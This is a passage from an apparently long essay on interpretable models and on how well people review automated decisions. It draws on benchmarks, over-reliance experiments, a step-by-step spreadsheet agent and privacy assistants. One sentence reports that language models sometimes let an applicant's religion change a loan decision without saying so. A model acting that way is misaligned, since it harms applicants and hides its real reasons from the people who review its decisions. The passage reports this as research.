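The argument fits some practical experience. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from very messy records, some dating from the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, and engineers spotted errors in the data because they could read the simpler model. She also cites Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, who told Breiman that a large scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights,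 though Breiman thought this was an exception.

Rudin says the argument requires enough noise and a simple family of models that can approximate the complex one. Classifying photographs fails the first condition, because the picture itself determines whether the label "chair" is correct. A weighted sum often fails the second. For example, it can't represent a risk of rearrest that falls with age and then levels off, although an additive model can. The comparison also has to include the black box, because if *F* contains only trees, a tree within one percentage point of the best one may still be much less accurate than the best neural network. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than theory.

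The 1,000 requests illustrate a further problem for delegated decisions. The simpler rule predicts the user's hurried answers almost as well as the full rule, but it is wrong about what she wanted in the same 20 cases, which may be the ones she cares about most. In medicine, much of the noise is chance that no model could predict, whereas a user's slips hide a preference she really has.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

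It now looks too strong to say, as Rudin did in 2025, that huge neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems" and can't make one. That was a reasonable summary of the older comparisons, but developers have since improved the *tabular foundation model*, a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of tables, many of them synthetic. Given a new table, it uses the rows with known outcomes to predict the missing outcomes without further training.

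TabArena is a public benchmark that compares such networks with other methods. The first leaderboard, in *TabArena* (2025), had ordinary neural networks and boosted trees close together at the top and linear models last. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a company's report on its own foundation model, reproduces the October 2026 leaderboard, which has 99 entries tested on 51 datasets. The main interpretable entry is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model of the kind Caruana and colleagues used.

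| Method | Type | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1,410 | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned and combined | Additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| EBM, tuned | Additive model | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Linear model, tuned and combined | Weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

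"Combined" entries merge several fitted models, which makes them harder to interpret, so the single tuned EBM is the fairer example of an interpretable model. An Elo rating, as in chess, reflects how often a method beats the others. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. By the same formula, the combined EBM should lose to Kumo-Tabular about 98% of the time and to LightGBM about 71% of the time.

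Elo ratings don't show how large the wins are, so the last column compares each method with the best of the 99 on each dataset. Where an EBM had an error of 0.15, the best method would typically have had an error of about 0.12. LightGBM was nearly as far behind the best method, so the older choice between boosted trees and a readable model mattered much less than the newer choice of whether to use a foundation model. *TabTune* (2025) puts foundation models 2 to 4 percentage points ahead of boosted trees in ordinary accuracy.

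The EBM did better at sorting cases into categories, such as granting or refusing a request, than at predicting amounts. LightGBM's expected win rate against the combined EBM was about 66% for categories and 89% for amounts. The foundation models' lead may also shrink outside standard tests. Cheng and colleagues report results from BeyondArena, a suite of 142 datasets that includes tests on later dates and new groups of cases. TabPFN-3.5's expected win rate against LightGBM was about 93% on TabArena but 79% on BeyondArena. BeyondArena has no EBM entry, so it doesn't show whether interpretable models also come closer to the foundation models on these datasets.

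Some recent studies still find no meaningful gap. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost (another form of boosted trees) 0.8439, and the foundation model TabICL 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand to ignore differences below 0.005. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. This difference in speed would matter for an assistant that has to run on a phone.

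*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a moderate gap, with an AUC of 0.917 for its black box and 0.900 for an additive model. It argues for keeping the black box and adding explanations, because predictions reconstructed from the explanations came close to the black box's own. But the paper measures this closeness only on average, so the result doesn't help a user check a single refusal.

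The accuracy gap probably depends on how the inputs combine. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many inputs. The choice of readable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best at predicting amounts, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into categories. A vendor that tries only one readable model may therefore miss a better one. TabArena may also miss better readable models, since it includes no scoring systems or optimised small trees, but I expect few of these to close the gap because they are more restricted than EBMs.

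If an interpretable assistant is three percentage points less accurate than a black box and makes 50 decisions a month, its user gets one or two extra mistakes in that time. She might accept that if she can find the cause of a mistake and correct it, because the correction also keeps the mistake from recurring. With the black box, she would start with fewer mistakes but might see the same one repeatedly.

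### Opening part of a tabular black box

*TabPFN* networks and their relatives are hard to inspect. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some recognisable structure inside them but says researchers understand very little about how the networks compute predictions.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) presents a model in which only the last step is interpretable. A neural network compares a new case with the training cases and gives each training case a weight, and the prediction is the weighted average of their outcomes. On 55 datasets, the model performed about as well as existing foundation models. A privacy assistant built this way might refuse a request because 80% of the weight fell on three earlier requests that the user had refused. If the user sees that one of those refusals was a mistake, she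 can remove it. But she can't see why the network rates the requests as similar, and if the weight is spread over thousands of old cases, she can't check them all.

*XNNTab* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to give a neural network simpler internal features. It beat interpretable models on nearly all of its datasets and performed as well as or slightly worse than XGBoost, a boosted-tree model. A reader can see which features contributed to a prediction, but has to rely on someone else's descriptions of what those features mean.

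### Text, images and open-ended tasks

All these comparisons use tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or the number of earlier offences. A photograph, by contrast, is a grid of pixels, and no short rule about individual pixels can recognise a face. Free text has the same problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate work on both images and text.

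She attributes this to the lack of noise, which seems only partly right for an assistant. An email may be clear even when it is uncertain whether the user would want to answer it. Her second condition fails anyway, since no simple function of the raw words comes close to what a language model does. A scorecard also can't write a reply or a travel plan.

A scorecard could still determine whether the assistant may send the reply, based on a few facts such as whether the recipient is a stranger and whether the message mentions money. Something would first have to extract those facts from the text.

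A *concept bottleneck model* does this with two parts. A neural network first turns the raw input into a few named concepts, and a simple model then computes the answer from those concepts alone:

input → concepts → answer

For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might be "hooked beak" and "red throat". A birdwatcher who sees that the throat is orange can correct that concept and get a new answer. People have to choose the concepts and label training examples with them. The model can't directly use a fact that nobody included.

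The first part remains a black box, so the birdwatcher doesn't learn why the network classified the throat as red. If the network passes on graded scores, such as 0.83 for "red throat", training may also lead it to encode information besides the throat's color in the exact value. Passing on only yes or no limits this but can reduce accuracy.

A language model can do the first step without special training. Suppose it reads the hiking app's privacy policy and fills in the four entries of the permission assistant's scorecard, and the scorecard then decides. The user can read the scorecard's rule and check each entry, including the false one about a third party, but she can't follow how the language model arrived at that entry. Even if it showed her a sentence from the policy as its basis, that sentence might not be what produced the entry.

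This matters less than it would if the language model made the decision itself. Language models sometimes change a loan decision because of an applicant's religion without mentioning it. Here, such a hidden influence can affect the outcome only by changing one of the four entries, which the user can check against the facts.

The weak point is the accuracy of the entries, because even a readable rule can produce a wrong decision when an entry is wrong. If the language model gets each of the four entries right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, all four are right for only about 89% of requests. Some of the errors won't change the decision.

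## Experiments on how well people review automated decisions

A readable rule only helps a user who notices that something is wrong. To measure how often people notice, researchers show them a model's outputs, some of them wrong, and record which mistakes they correct. In most of these experiments, the model advises and the person makes the final decision. Checking a decision that software has already made is different, but it also depends on recognising a bad output.

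### Apartment prices with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers used a model to help them estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and people saw either its formula or a black box. The versions predicted the same price for almost every apartment.

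The formula was a weighted sum. The two-fact version started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. For each of these, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so it had the property Lipton calls simulatability. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact black box, although following its predictions more closely would have helped them. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but the model alone did better than both.

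The last two apartments were unusual. The researchers invented one, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, far too much for a home that sleeps one or two people. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people with a black box. The published statistics imply a small difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, the difference was about 0.3. For the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price, but those who saw it made larger errors in estimating the actual price.

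### Why the formula hid the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, since people reading the model's weights may not notice that the apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one already has in mind. People who understood the formula had just worked out the model's high price themselves. People with a black box guessed that the model's price would be lower, apparently because they assumed it would allow for the odd layout.

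In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model and then revised their estimates. This time the formula did not make them any worse at correcting the mistakes. The researchers also measured how far the model moved each person:

weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Here *u*₁ is the person's first estimate, *m* is the model's prediction and *u*₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the short visible formula and the black-box model that used eight facts.

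The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation with 800 people. The researchers removed that anchor by no longer asking people to guess the model's prediction. They also warned half the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated prices, as before, by about 0.35 standard deviations, but the formula made no significant difference among people who got the warning.

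This is fairly good evidence for overload, but the warning named the exact facts to look at, so it might have corrected inattention from any cause. People may instead have trusted the model more because they could see how it worked. In the first experiment, people with the short formula reported more confidence in the model than people with the eight-fact black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The second experiment found no such difference, yet the formula still made the mistake harder to notice.

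The participants with a black box could still see all eight facts about the apartment, so the experiments are evidence about showing people a model's weights, not its inputs. They also aren't evidence against inspecting a rule at leisure. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading their own formula and seeing that it gave bathrooms too much weight, a flaw that would have been harder to find in a black box.

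They advise having people make their own prediction first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it. A permission assistant could do this by showing the user its four recorded entries and leaving the points for a second screen.

### When an explanation is worth checking

*Over-reliance* means accepting a system's wrong answers. Before 2022, most experiments found that explanations left over-reliance unchanged or made it worse. In tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, explanations seemed to make people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

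Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations can fail to reduce overreliance because of the task. If an AI answers a question about a passage and explains its answer in a paragraph, checking the paragraph takes about as much effort as reading the passage. A person who wants to save effort will accept the answer without doing either. They therefore predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance when checking them was much easier than doing the task.

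A study with 731 people used a simulated AI that suggested which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50. The estimated effect was 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76), which appears to be in log-odds. If so, the route cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit by about four fifths.

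Further studies varied the effort and the reward:

- Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than having no explanation, presumably because following them through a large maze is tedious.
- When the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, none of the wrong suggestions fooled anyone, although only 15 people saw this version.
- When a correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent, people accepted fewer wrong exits.
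- In a last study, people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

These results show that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is correct however the AI found it, but a line such as "location data is sensitive" doesn't establish whether an assistant should have refused a request. The simulated AI's explanations also exposed its mistakes every time. A real post-hoc explanation may look just as sensible when the output is wrong, and *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which wrong text and wrong highlighting together misled people more than either did alone.

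Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tried this and other methods. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones, and they performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its review screen by customer satisfaction might therefore choose one that makes reviewers perform worse.

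The effect of an explanation can also depend on what a person already believes about the system. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built a tool that rated how positive a piece of writing was, using a weighted sum of words. One version showed only the overall rating, while the other also coloured each word by its weight. The colours reassured people who had found the rating surprising or had no idea how the tool worked. People who already had a coherent theory of how it worked lost confidence, because they focused on words it had misjudged.

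Springer and Whittaker treat that loss of confidence as a cost. It may have been justified, since the tool explained only a quarter of the variation in mood and was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average. The participants could also judge the tool unusually well, because they knew how they had felt about the experiences they described. A user checking whether an assistant did what she wanted has the same advantage, because she knows what she wanted.

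### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only newer experiments on generative AI, such as chatbots.

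| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370, from 74 papers | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect of adding an explanation | No significant difference | Larger gains over the person alone |

In both analyses, AI helped people on average, but people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The 2026 figure for this gap, −0.35, is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results because few of the newer experiments tested the AI by itself. Without outliers, the gap shrinks to −0.20.

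The results behind the 2024 average varied widely between tasks. Adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better at the task (−0.54), but the two together did better than either alone when the person was better (+0.46). One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several kinds of material. People alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. People alone scored 81% when identifying birds, compared with 73% for the AI and 90% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

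This is encouraging for delegated decisions that depend on what a user wants, which she usually knows better than her assistant does, but less so for those that depend on facts such as who owns an app's server. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. An assistant could divide the work this way by looking up the server's owner and asking the user whether she minds. However, the analysis compared separate experiments, so it can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

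The two analyses differ on whether explanations help. The earlier one found no significant effect and suggested that researchers put less emphasis on explanations. In the newer one, people gained more from AI that explained itself (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers. A different company's model audited 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

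Even if the effect is real, people may not be catching more mistakes. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right. Without explanations, a person accepts 70 of the right answers and rejects 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so she makes 75 correct decisions. Persuasive explanations then lead her to accept 88 of the right answers and reject only 1 of the wrong ones. Her total rises to 89, although she catches fewer mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the same doubt about earlier studies in which explanations improved performance. To settle the question, researchers have to report separately what people do when the AI is wrong.

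### An explained court ruling

An experiment shows how explanations can affect a person's willingness to challenge a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with AI assistance, according to the November 2026 ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

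Explanations raised confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation.

Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says the explanations help people understand how AI works and also signal respect. Respect appears to be the larger factor, accounting for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. The release does not mention any test of what participants understood.

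The two kinds of explanation also had nearly the same effect. A description of how an AI works in general lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, and the explanation of the recommendation lowered it by 0.93. The gap would probably have been larger if people had used the explanations to judge the ruling, because a litigant can't learn from a general description whether the AI got her case right.

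Other research also suggests that a process can seem fair to people who don't understand it much better. In a pilot reported in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), ratings of a decision procedure's fairness correlated with trust in the decision-maker at 0.78, but with the understandability of the explanation at only 0.23, which was not statistically significant. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that making an AI judge's decisions more interpretable narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges. The preference for human judges seemed to come largely from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness.

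Fewer appeals would be a good result if explanations discouraged only hopeless ones. In group workshops for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal," while another pointed out that an explanation might show there was no reason to appeal. To test whether explanations discourage only hopeless appeals, researchers would need to give some participants a correct ruling and others a ruling containing a mistake, and see whether the explanation reduced appeals in both groups. The Dublin experiment is evidence that participants were less willing to challenge a ruling, not that they understood it better. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) warns against judging decision support only by confidence and trust, and recommends measuring whether people recover from errors.

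### A spreadsheet agent that stops at each step

In the experiments so far, people judged a single answer. An agent makes a series of choices, and an early mistake can be hard to see in the finished work. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent for Microsoft Excel called PISTA that lets the user check each choice as it happens:

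1. Before starting, PISTA lists its plan and the assumptions it intends to make, such as how to treat missing values. The user can edit the list.
2. It stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that later steps depend on.
3. At each stop, it shows an explanation, the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills.
4. The user can ask a question, correct that step alone, or go on. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

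Showing the formula saves the user a lot of work, because she can check one formula instead of, say, the 500 cells it fills. The formula also produces the numbers in the spreadsheet, whereas the explanation beside it is the language model's account of what it did.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with PISTA and another with a plain version of the same agent without these features. The plain agent made all its changes at once and then wrote a summary. People or the tool found an average of 2.12 issues per session with PISTA, compared with 1.75 with the plain agent, but the paper reports no significance test for this difference. People completed nearly the same share of the task's requirements with PISTA (53%) as without it (50%).

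Their understanding improved more clearly. When asked to explain what the agent had done and why, people made 4.38 relevant points on average after using PISTA and 2.94 after using the plain agent (p = 0.015). They also rated PISTA as more helpful and felt more in control of it.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude from participants' comments that people caught errors they would have missed in a review afterwards. One participant noticed a decision about conditional formatting that they would not have thought to check. Another said the output would have been zero if they hadn't gone back and looked. Five said they would have missed discrepancies entirely without the list of assumptions.

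These reports are plausible, but people can't observe what they would have missed. The comparison also changed two things at once, since users of the plain agent saw neither the steps as they happened nor a record of them later. A third group that read the same formulas and assumptions after the work was finished would have shown whether seeing the steps as they happened made a difference. This matters for delegation because users who have to approve every step delegate little of the work.

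More visibility can also make people less careful. One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Only six of the 16 participants used the feature that showed the formulas and cell ranges, while ten used the written explanations. Sabouri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled users, so relying on the explanations alone could be risky.

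### Whether review depends on transparency

People in these experiments didn't need to see how a model computes its output to catch its mistakes. Those who best corrected the predicted price of the three-bathroom apartment couldn't see the formula, and a person can check a route through a maze without knowing how the AI found it. But all the experiments gave people the facts of the case. A user who sees only "Request denied" is like someone who sees a predicted price but not the apartment, and would presumably do much worse.

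Seeing how the model worked was not enough either. The apartment formula was short, accurate and fully visible, and people still overlooked a mistake that followed directly from it. They did better when they had evidence that took less effort to check than doing the task themselves, or a warning about where to look. An interpretable model can provide such evidence, but its designers also have to decide what to show first.

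The claim that review depends on transparency therefore holds best in a narrower form. A user needs to see the facts the assistant relied on in order to find out which was wrong. She needs to see the rule mainly when she suspects the rule itself is bad, and then she needs time to study it.

Mistakes are also far more common in laboratory tasks than they would be in a good product. In the mazes, one answer in five was wrong. If an assistant gets only one decision in 50 wrong, a user who spends 30 seconds on each check may need 25 minutes to find the mistake. The reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues implies that she will probably check only the decisions that matter a lot to her or have already caused her trouble.

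Most participants in the apartment and maze experiments were online workers who earned a few dollars and, unlike an assistant's user, didn't have to live with the results. The 2026 meta-analysis found that online workers tended to gain less from AI than other people did. A user may also come to know her assistant's habits over months, which could make her better at spotting its mistakes or more used to accepting its decisions.

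The apartment and maze experiments also left out false inputs. The apartment facts and maze walls were accurate by design, so people only had to judge how the model used them. In the hiking example, the arithmetic is right but the entry about the server is wrong, and to notice the error the user has to compare the entry with something she knows from elsewhere. A warning about unusual cases would not help her either, because a third party asking for sensitive data is, as far as the assistant can tell, an ordinary request.

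## Studies of assistants that make privacy choices

Researchers have been building software to answer requests like the hiking app's for more than a decade, so privacy assistants are probably the longest-studied kind of delegated decision. Liu, Andersen and colleagues estimate in *A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions* that an average phone has 50 or more apps, many of which ask for two or three permissions. Its owner may have 100 or more settings to choose, and people's preferences differ too much for one set of defaults to suit everyone.

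### What 39 assistants let their users see

Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), screened 1,697 papers from 2013 to 2023 and, after following up citations, reviewed 39 that describe an AI-based privacy assistant. Some of these assistants set permissions, which a phone's operating system enforces. Others record preferences, which a company may ignore, and others help people decide who should see a post or photo.

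| What the reviewers looked for | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| A classifier that people can't easily understand, such as a neural network | 13 |
| A transparent classifier, such as a decision tree | 6 |
| A mixture of both | 4 |
| Explicit attention to explaining decisions | 1 |
| A way to revoke a decision within the assistant | 2 |
| A user study that evaluates the assistant | 16, of which 12 were of low or very low quality |

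The first three rows cover only 23 systems, because many of the others use different methods, such as hand-written rules or game theory. Elsewhere the review gives the number of systems with a transparent model as 16, presumably because that figure includes rules and clustering. The review classifies systems by type of model, so a decision tree with a thousand endpoints would still count as transparent.

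A phone's owner can usually change a permission in the system settings, so the low number for revocation is less alarming than it looks. But the assistant may not learn from a change made there, and may make the same choice next time.

The assistants also tell users little about the requests. Most of those that give any information name only the type of data. According to the reviewers' summary, at most two also name the organisation requesting it. The hiking app's user would have needed that name, because the assistant was wrong about who ran the server.

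It is hard to say which of the 39 assistants works best because some researchers measured how often their assistant predicted a user's choice, while others measured how well it detected leaks or how acceptable people found its suggestions. Many tested only on stored data, which Morel and colleagues say may not capture what users expect. They also warn that an assistant trained on past behaviour can reinforce it. If a user once granted location access carelessly, the assistant may treat that as a preference, grant access again, and count each new grant as further evidence of the preference.

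### Automatic refusal and automatic consent

Most of these assistants leave the last step to the user. Morel and Fischer-Hübner (2023), in *Automating privacy decisions*, distinguish three levels of automation:

- **Manual:** The user makes each choice herself, for example when a phone asks about permissions as she installs an app.
- **Semi-automated:** Software recommends an answer or asks at a suitable moment, but nothing happens until she acts.
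- **Fully automated:** Software chooses and carries out the choice. One research system granted or denied phone permissions based on the user's past behaviour, and asked her only when it was uncertain.

They argue that full automation almost always conflicts with EU law unless the software is refusing something. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. If software accepts a request that the user never saw, she has taken no action and doesn't know what she accepted. The browser extension "I don't care about cookies", for instance, gets rid of cookie banners by accepting them, so on this argument the websites have no valid consent.

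Some researchers have proposed that an assistant could consent for the user but hold the data "in escrow" while the user reviews the decision. Morel and Fischer-Hübner reply that this is still an opt-out, and a person who fails to opt out has not consented.

Refusals, unlike acceptances, need no consent, and the GDPR explicitly allows people to object to some uses of their data by automated means. A tool that rejects every cookie banner can therefore be lawful, even though automatically accepting every banner does not count as consent.

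A user who switched on the assistant and chose its rule in January could hardly have been informed about an app she installed in March, even if setting up the assistant arguably counts as acting. A narrow instruction, such as "always let this app use my location to draw trails", seems closer to what the law asks for.

The argument also applies only when a company relies on consent. The GDPR recognises six legal grounds for using personal data, and a bank's app can forward account details for a transfer because its contract with the customer requires it. Making choices manually also does not guarantee that they are informed. Morel and Fischer-Hübner cite an estimate that reading every privacy policy would take a person more than 200 hours a year, and they acknowledge that people click through requests out of habit. For this reason, they prefer semi-automated tools.

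If the hiking assistant followed this advice, it would refuse requests on its own and ask the user to confirm any grant. That would protect her data, but refusals would get the least scrutiny. The assistant's mistake about the server led to a refusal, so she would still need a list of recent refusals, with the entries behind each one. The law may not entitle her to that list. Morel and colleagues note that the GDPR may not apply to an assistant that a person runs on her own device for private purposes.

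### Profiles of like-minded users

A semi-automated assistant from Carnegie Mellon University has one of the few user studies that the reviewers rated as high quality. An early draft of the research, *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, by Liu, Andersen and colleagues, explains how the assistant works:

1. The researchers collected the permission settings of 84 Android users.
2. They grouped the users by *hierarchical clustering*, which typically starts with each person in a separate group and keeps merging the most similar groups. Each final group gave them a *privacy profile*, a set of typical choices.
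3. A new user answers a few questions, which a decision tree uses to match her to a profile.
4. The assistant recommends that profile's settings, and she accepts or rejects them.

Suppose a user says that games should not have her location, and the assistant recommends denying it to shopping apps too. The assistant could truthfully explain, on a single screen, that people who gave her answer usually deny it to both kinds of app. She can check whether she gave that answer and whether she agrees with the recommendation. She would need the other people's settings to check the grouping, but she has little need to check it, because the recommendation is only a guess about what she wants.

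However, a profile does little to catch factual mistakes. It describes what similar people chose for a type of app and a type of data, so it would not show that the assistant was wrong about who owns a particular app's server.

In the final version of the research, *Follow My Recommendations* (2016), Liu, Andersen and colleagues tested the assistant with 72 people on their own phones. The participants accepted 78.7% of its recommendations. They then received daily "privacy nudges" encouraging them to review their settings, and changed only 5.1% of the settings they had accepted. For every 100 recommendations, they accepted about 79 and kept about 75.

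This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey because the nudges gave people repeated reasons to reconsider. Still, the 75 recommendations out of 100 that people kept weren't necessarily right. Some people may have kept settings because they had no strong opinion or hadn't noticed a problem, and the recommendations may have influenced what they thought they wanted. If the assistant had applied all 100 without asking, 21 of the settings would have been ones people rejected when given the choice.

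### Topic-based explanations for photographs

PEAK, an assistant that labels photographs as public or private, starts with a model that is harder to read and adds explanations to it. As Ayci, Özgür and colleagues (2023) describe in *PEAK*, a commercial image-recognition service first gives each photograph 20 tags, such as "tree" or "baby". The researchers then reduce the tags to 20 topics by approximating one large table as the product of two smaller ones:

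*X* ≈ *W* × *H*

*X* records how strongly each tag applies to each photograph, *W* how strongly each photograph belongs to each topic, and *H* how strongly each tag belongs to each topic. The researchers named the topics by hand, so "tree", "park" and "wood", for example, became Nature. A black-box random forest predicts "public" or "private" from the topics, and SHAP assigns each topic a share of the prediction.

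PEAK doesn't show the SHAP values to the user. It divides each one by the total size of all of them and uses the results to choose a sentence:

| Category | Condition | What the sentence tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | One topic has more than 0.7 of the total | The photograph is private because it is related to Child |
| Opposing | Topics on both sides have at least 0.2 | It is related to Child, which suggests private, but also to Design, so it is public |
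| Collaborative | Topics on one side add up to at least 0.8 | It is private because it is related to People, Fashion and Room |
| Weak | None of the above | The sentence names the three largest topics |

Suppose Child and People have SHAP values of 0.24 and 0.06 towards "private", and Nature has 0.02 towards "public". Ignoring direction, the values add up to 0.32, so Child's share is 0.75 and the user reads a sentence about Child only. She also sees the photograph's tags for that topic next to the sentence.

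The tags are probably the most useful part for a reviewer. If PEAK has marked a photograph of a doll as private because of the tag "baby", its owner can see the mistake immediately. The sentence is less reliable because it shares SHAP's weakness: a topic's share doesn't show what would happen if the topic were absent. Ayci and colleagues also note that a topic can affect the prediction because the photograph lacks it, which they think may be unnecessary to show users. But a photograph might be labelled public mainly because the service failed to tag a person in it, and its owner would need to know that.

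Ayci and colleagues showed people 16 photographs with PEAK's explanations and asked whether each explanation was detailed enough, satisfying and understandable. The average ratings were 3.88, 3.62 and 3.80 out of 5. Participants didn't have to find mistakes or predict what PEAK would do, so the ratings show only that they liked the explanations.

The study's attention check suggests that ratings are a weak test. Two of the 16 explanations deliberately had nothing to do with the picture, to identify participants who weren't paying attention. Of the 57 participants, 12 (about a fifth) failed this check, and the researchers left them out. That is normal practice in online surveys, but an assistant's users will often be inattentive too.

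PEAK can also help another assistant decide when to involve the user. PURE, an earlier system by the same four researchers, labels a photograph only when it is sufficiently certain. On 5,000 test photographs, it decided 66% with an accuracy of 96.3% and left 34% to the user. The researchers then let PEAK decide the uncertain photographs that it labelled private with a Dominant or Collaborative explanation. This reduced the user's share to 23%, and accuracy on the photographs the software decided fell to 95.9%. By these figures, the user answers 542 fewer questions and the software makes about 35 more mistakes.

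This seems a reasonable trade, because the additional decisions are all against sharing. The user can still publish a photograph that PEAK wrongly kept private, but she may not be able to recall one it wrongly made public. However, PEAK's training data counted a photograph as private if even one of the strangers who labelled it thought so, and its owner may disagree.

### Predicting permissions for AI agents

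An AI agent booking a flight may need the user's name, date of birth, passport and credit card, and this may become clear only during the task. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that asking the user about each item would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They therefore built a model that predicts the user's answers.

They recruited 205 people and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person considered 20 tasks in areas such as travel, health and finance, and chose one of four answers for each item of data: always share, share but ask next time, don't share but ask next time, or never share. The predictor combines two sources of information:

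1. A neural network compares the user's past answers with other people's and predicts what she would choose. The system keeps only its most confident predictions.
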